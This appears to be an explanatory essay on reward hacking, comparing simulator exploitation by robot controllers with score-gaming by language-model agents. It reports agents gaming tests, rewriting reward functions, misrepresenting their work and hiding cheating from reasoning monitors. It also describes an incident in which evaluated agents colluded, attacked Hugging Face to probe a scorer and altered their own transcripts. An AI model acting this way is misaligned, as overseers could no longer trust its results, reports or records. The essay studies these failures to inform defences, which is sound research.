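In one traffic task, a policy drives a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge, but larger ones stop the car on the slip road, because merging slows the many cars already on the motorway. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 20 metres a second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 travel at 25, the average rises to 23.75, although the stopped car never arrives. A team that had tested only smaller networks would not have seen this problem.

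A policy can also become more capable without a larger network. When Pan and colleagues trained policies for longer, the flawed reward rose while the true one fell. Finer control over the actions left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one.

These are mostly cases of specification gaming, because the car would also stop in a perfect traffic simulator. Some of the Riverraid agents exploited a simulator bug, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure how such exploitation changes with ability. It supports a similar conclusion about simulator errors only by analogy.

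Researchers had already seen too much optimisation do harm when the reward was learned from people's preferences. Pan and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained language models to summarise text. In both projects, the reward was a neural network's prediction of which results people would prefer. Some optimisation against these predictions improved the results, but too much made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising. Researchers call this *reward-model overoptimisation*. As with a policy in a learned simulator, optimisation had moved the results away from the data on which the predictions were reliable.

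A policy can exploit some flaws only once it becomes competent. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added a false bonus to each of three simulated control tasks. In one task, a running robot earned extra reward when its front end was low and its speed was high, to imitate a sensor failure. Random movements were unlikely to trigger any of the bonuses, but a standard learning algorithm found and exploited all three.

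Opryshko and colleagues prevented this with a filter. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, the filter forecasts two versions of the agent's future policy, one trained with that experience and one without. It rejects the experience if the agent's current value estimate is lower for the version trained with it. The filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, the filter needs some initial data that contains no exploitation, and in the main experiments it used the exact simulator to make its forecasts.

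*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that stronger models exploited the score less. It compares how well an agent's program does on visible tests and on hidden ones. Weak and strong models both came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general ability rose, though even the strongest models had one. The paper measured ability crudely, by scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

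The traffic and coding results are compatible if exploitation depends on whether an exploit scores higher than good work. Blocking the slip road gets more reward than merging, so a better optimiser ends up blocking it. The parcel robot's leaning gait is similar, because it is faster than any normal gait in the faulty simulator. In the coding test, a correct program already gets full marks on the visible tests, so a model that can write one gains nothing from a shortcut. If this explanation is right, greater ability reduces exploitation when good work can get the top score and increases it when an exploit can score higher. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

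### Predicting when cheating takes over

Honest solutions and exploits also compete during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems in which they had left one of two loopholes. In some runs, the model could write its own test function and earn full reward by passing that instead of the real tests. In others, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could write code that returned only those answers. The reward was

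0.5 × (code compiles) + 3 × (code passes the real tests or the loophole's weaker check),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A correct program and a successful cheat therefore both earned 3.5.

The researchers define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the loophole. In 325 training runs, a model's initial rate of cheating did not determine when onset occurred. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

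Making more attempts at each problem could make cheating start earlier. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one cheat is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. Training can reinforce a trick only after some attempt has used it, so more attempts make it easier to find a rare loophole, just as a larger search helps a robot controller find a rare bug in the simulated physics. Cheating also started earlier when training began with easy problems than with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the cheats.

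To predict the onset, they built a simulator of the training process. For each programming problem, SimHack keeps the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheat and any other result. At each simulated step it does the following:

1. It draws a batch of attempts at random from these probabilities.
2. It compares the reward for each attempt with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem.
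3. It adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, using rules fitted to a few real training runs. Rewarding a cheat on one problem can therefore make cheating more likely on others.

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight new training plans for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%, probably because the onset varies so much from run to run.

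They also used SimHack to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. Choosing orderings in an imperfect simulator can fail for the same reasons as choosing a robot's gait in simulation, so it was important that they checked the result in real training runs. Across the eight orderings, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

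SimHack can help delay exploitation, but it leaves the loophole in place. It also needs a program that detects cheating, which was feasible here because the researchers had planted the loopholes themselves. An exploit that nobody recognised would not count towards the onset of exploitation.

### When agents write the controller

Language-model agents have begun to design controllers. Unlike a policy in training, an agent that can edit files might change the simulator or the scoring program instead of improving the controller.

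Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, took precautions against this when they tested Praxist, a system from the company Sapient Intelligence in which groups of agents write programs, test them and pass their findings on to the next group. One task was to land a simulated 29-tonne rocket from a height of 2 kilometres. The agents began with a controller that succeeded in 4.03% of 12,288 simulated landings. After 12 rounds with 16 agents each, the team selected a controller that succeeded in all 12,288. This controller is a conventional program with no neural network, and the agents optimised it without reinforcement learning.

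The researchers froze the physics, the test data and the scoring program, so the agents could change only the controller. Without this rule, an agent could have raised its score by making the rocket lighter or the landing limits looser. Even a search that can't edit the physics may alter it indirectly. For example, the soft robots' small bodies caused their simulator to take longer time steps.

The program scored each landing when the first leg touched the ground. A badly simulated bounce therefore couldn't improve the score, as it might have if the program had waited for the rocket to settle. The program calculated the moment of contact by interpolating between time steps, which is important because each step lasted a tenth of a second. With the original controller, 5% of landings were faster than 66 metres a second, or 6.6 metres per step. Without interpolation, the rocket could have been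 several metres underground by the end of the step in which it landed.

A landing counted only if the rocket's position, speed, tilt, rotation and remaining fuel were all within limits, so a controller couldn't compensate for drifting sideways by descending more gently. The score still left out everything after first contact, and a rocket that passed could then bounce, tip over or break a leg. Li, Murtadha and colleagues make no claims about what happens after contact.

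Freezing a simulator keeps agents from changing it but doesn't make it accurate. If the frozen physics overstated the steering force from the rocket's fins, for example, the agents could have designed a controller that relied on the error. The controller also received the rocket's exact position and speed, which real sensors can't provide. The researchers report no test on hardware or in a different simulator, so exploitation in this case is anticipated rather than observed.

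The controller failed twice when run from all 122,880 starting positions in the test sets. This suggests that it had not just been fitted to the 12,288 cases used to select it. But the wider test used the same simulator and the same three sets of conditions, so it couldn't expose an error in either. Some margins were also thin. In the hardest set, one successful landing finished with 2.9% of its fuel, just above the 2% minimum.

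The team needed another safeguard for MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. Praxist's agents build on earlier attempts, so an improperly gained advantage can carry over to later attempts that break no rules. The researchers therefore excluded whole lines of attempts that they judged contaminated, and rejected 90,423 attempts during the campaign. On nine tasks, this removed the entire line behind the best result. The team substituted clean results, which lowered the medal on four of those tasks. Praxist still won medals on 60 of the 75 tasks.

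The number of rejected attempts doesn't measure how often agents cheated, because one bad attempt can disqualify many later attempts that were built on it. The researchers also judged their own system, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence that the remaining results are free of cheating.

### What carries over from controllers to agents

When options are chosen by an imperfect score, the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is, whether the options are robot gaits or programs written by agents. In Praxist's stock-trading study, Li, Murtadha and colleagues report that the strategy with the highest return of the campaign earned 53% a year on past market data, compared with 23% for holding equal amounts of the same shares. They acknowledge that this strategy had only a first-stage evaluation, with a single random seed, and broke three of the task's hard constraints. The best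 strategy that passed the full evaluation cleanly had a lower return. The 53% figure is therefore probably too optimistic as a forecast, even though the researchers tested each version of the strategy on market data from after its training period.

An independent reference is valuable for agents for the same reason as for robots. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* showed differences between models that the visible tests didn't, because the agents couldn't adjust their programs to pass the hidden ones. If developers repeatedly select models by their results on the hidden tests, those results will gradually become inflated too.

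### Reasoning about the score

A control policy can find a flaw only by triggering it during training. A walking robot's policy, for example, receives measurements of the robot's body but no information about the program that calculates its reward. A flaw can shape the policy only if triggering it earns more reward.

A language-model agent can read about its task, guess how the scorer works and try to exploit it on the first attempt. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small grid worlds designed to test safety. With no training on these tasks, the models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on a hidden safety objective. Behaviour that looked safe sometimes came from misunderstanding the task.

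A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had begun exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had started with unintentionally impossible tasks. The attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

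The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They put a great deal of effort into defeating this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not implemented. A control policy doesn't make this kind of mistake, because only the rewards it actually receives shape its behaviour.

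To anticipate exploitation by an agent, engineers therefore have to inspect the scorer for errors and also consider what the agent might believe about it, including false beliefs. They may also be unable to trust the agent's records. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Engineers who replay a robot's suspicious behaviour assume that the recorded commands are the ones the robot carried out.

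The incident is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way. The agents were assigned to break into software, many had no legitimate way to succeed, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched did not join the exchange. To analyse the transcripts, METR's investigators also relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

More controlled evidence comes from artificial settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on tasks that were progressively easier to game. In new environments, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1% of cases. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The review's main doubt is whether models would do this under natural conditions. The July incident makes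 that more plausible because nobody had designed the evaluation to provoke misconduct, although its impossible tasks put the agents under unusual pressure.

Misleading behaviour doesn't always involve visible reasoning about the score. *Why do models task game*, a forum post on research with DeepSeek v4 Pro and other models, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any sign of a plan to deceive in their written reasoning. They may just have learned a habit that tends to earn reward. If so, they would resemble a control policy more closely than the agents in the July incident did.

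### Penalising what people can see

Unlike robot controllers, many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. But training can make this reasoning less informative. Deng and colleagues, citing work on reasoning models by Baker and colleagues (2025), warn that if the reward includes a penalty for cheating that a monitor detects, models may learn to hide their cheating from the monitor instead of stopping. Anyone who relied on the monitor would then overestimate how well the penalty had worked.

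Training could teach a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, even if the model never set out to hide anything. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the model loses 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut. A mentioned shortcut then scores 0.5, less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still scores 1, so training would favour unmentioned shortcuts. Uncertainty penalties in learned simulators have a similar weakness, because they don't penalise errors that all the models in an ensemble share.

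Developers can instead leave the written reasoning out of the reward and use it only to look for cheating, much as robot engineers keep a second simulator for testing. This keeps the reasoning more reliable as evidence, but the shortcut still earns a reward until someone fixes the flaw. Deng and colleagues add that fixing every flaw becomes harder as models improve and training environments become more complex.

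### Was physical control an easy case?

The physical cases can be read as reassuring. Engineers have known about simulator exploitation since the 1990s and have mostly dealt with it by ordinary means. They corrected simulated friction and collisions, added missing delays, kept policies out of states with unreliable physics, and gave new controllers authority in stages. Learned controllers have run real tokamaks, and Google has used dozens of AlphaChip layouts in its products. More capable agents may need the same kind of work, including frozen simulators and hidden tests. Stronger coding models showed smaller gaps on hidden tests, which supports this view.

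A less reassuring reading is that these methods worked because hardware tests showed engineers easily and reliably whether a controller had failed. When the Go1 robot tried to run with its hip on the floor, it fell at the starting line, and no expert was needed to see the failure. The real floor also behaved the same way whatever the policy had learned in simulation. Many tasks that people give to language-model agents, such as writing a research report, have no comparable test. An expert may need hours to check the result and still miss a serious mistake.

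The physical cases somewhat support this second reading, because the evidence is weaker where reference evaluations are harder to run. Researchers could test small wheeled robots repeatedly and trace failures to specific simulator errors. On the TCV tokamak, the evidence for the one apparent reversal is a single discharge for each policy. In chip design, where full evaluations are slow and many designs are private, experts still disagree about how well AlphaChip works.

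Cost is only part of the explanation. Tokamak experiments are expensive, yet several teams have moved controllers from simulation to the machine with little trouble. These teams had well-understood equations and narrow goals, which also limited what a policy could exploit. Some work by language-model agents has similar advantages. Writing a program to sort a list, for instance, has a precise goal, and the result is easy to test on new lists.

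Agents that can reason about their evaluation are harder to evaluate. A walking policy has no concept of a test, so it won't behave well just because someone is checking. A more capable agent might recognise a test and behave differently during it, or try to interfere with the scorer. A reference evaluation for such an agent has to be accurate, inaccessible to the agent and hard to distinguish from normal use.

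The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, but ordinary engineering is still just as useful. In the physical cases, that engineering depended on measurements that the policy could influence only by changing how the machine behaved. Praxist's rocket task partly reproduced this arrangement by keeping the agents away from the physics and the scorer. Someone would still have to test the agents' controller in a different simulator or on a real rocket to find out whether it had exploited the frozen simulator.
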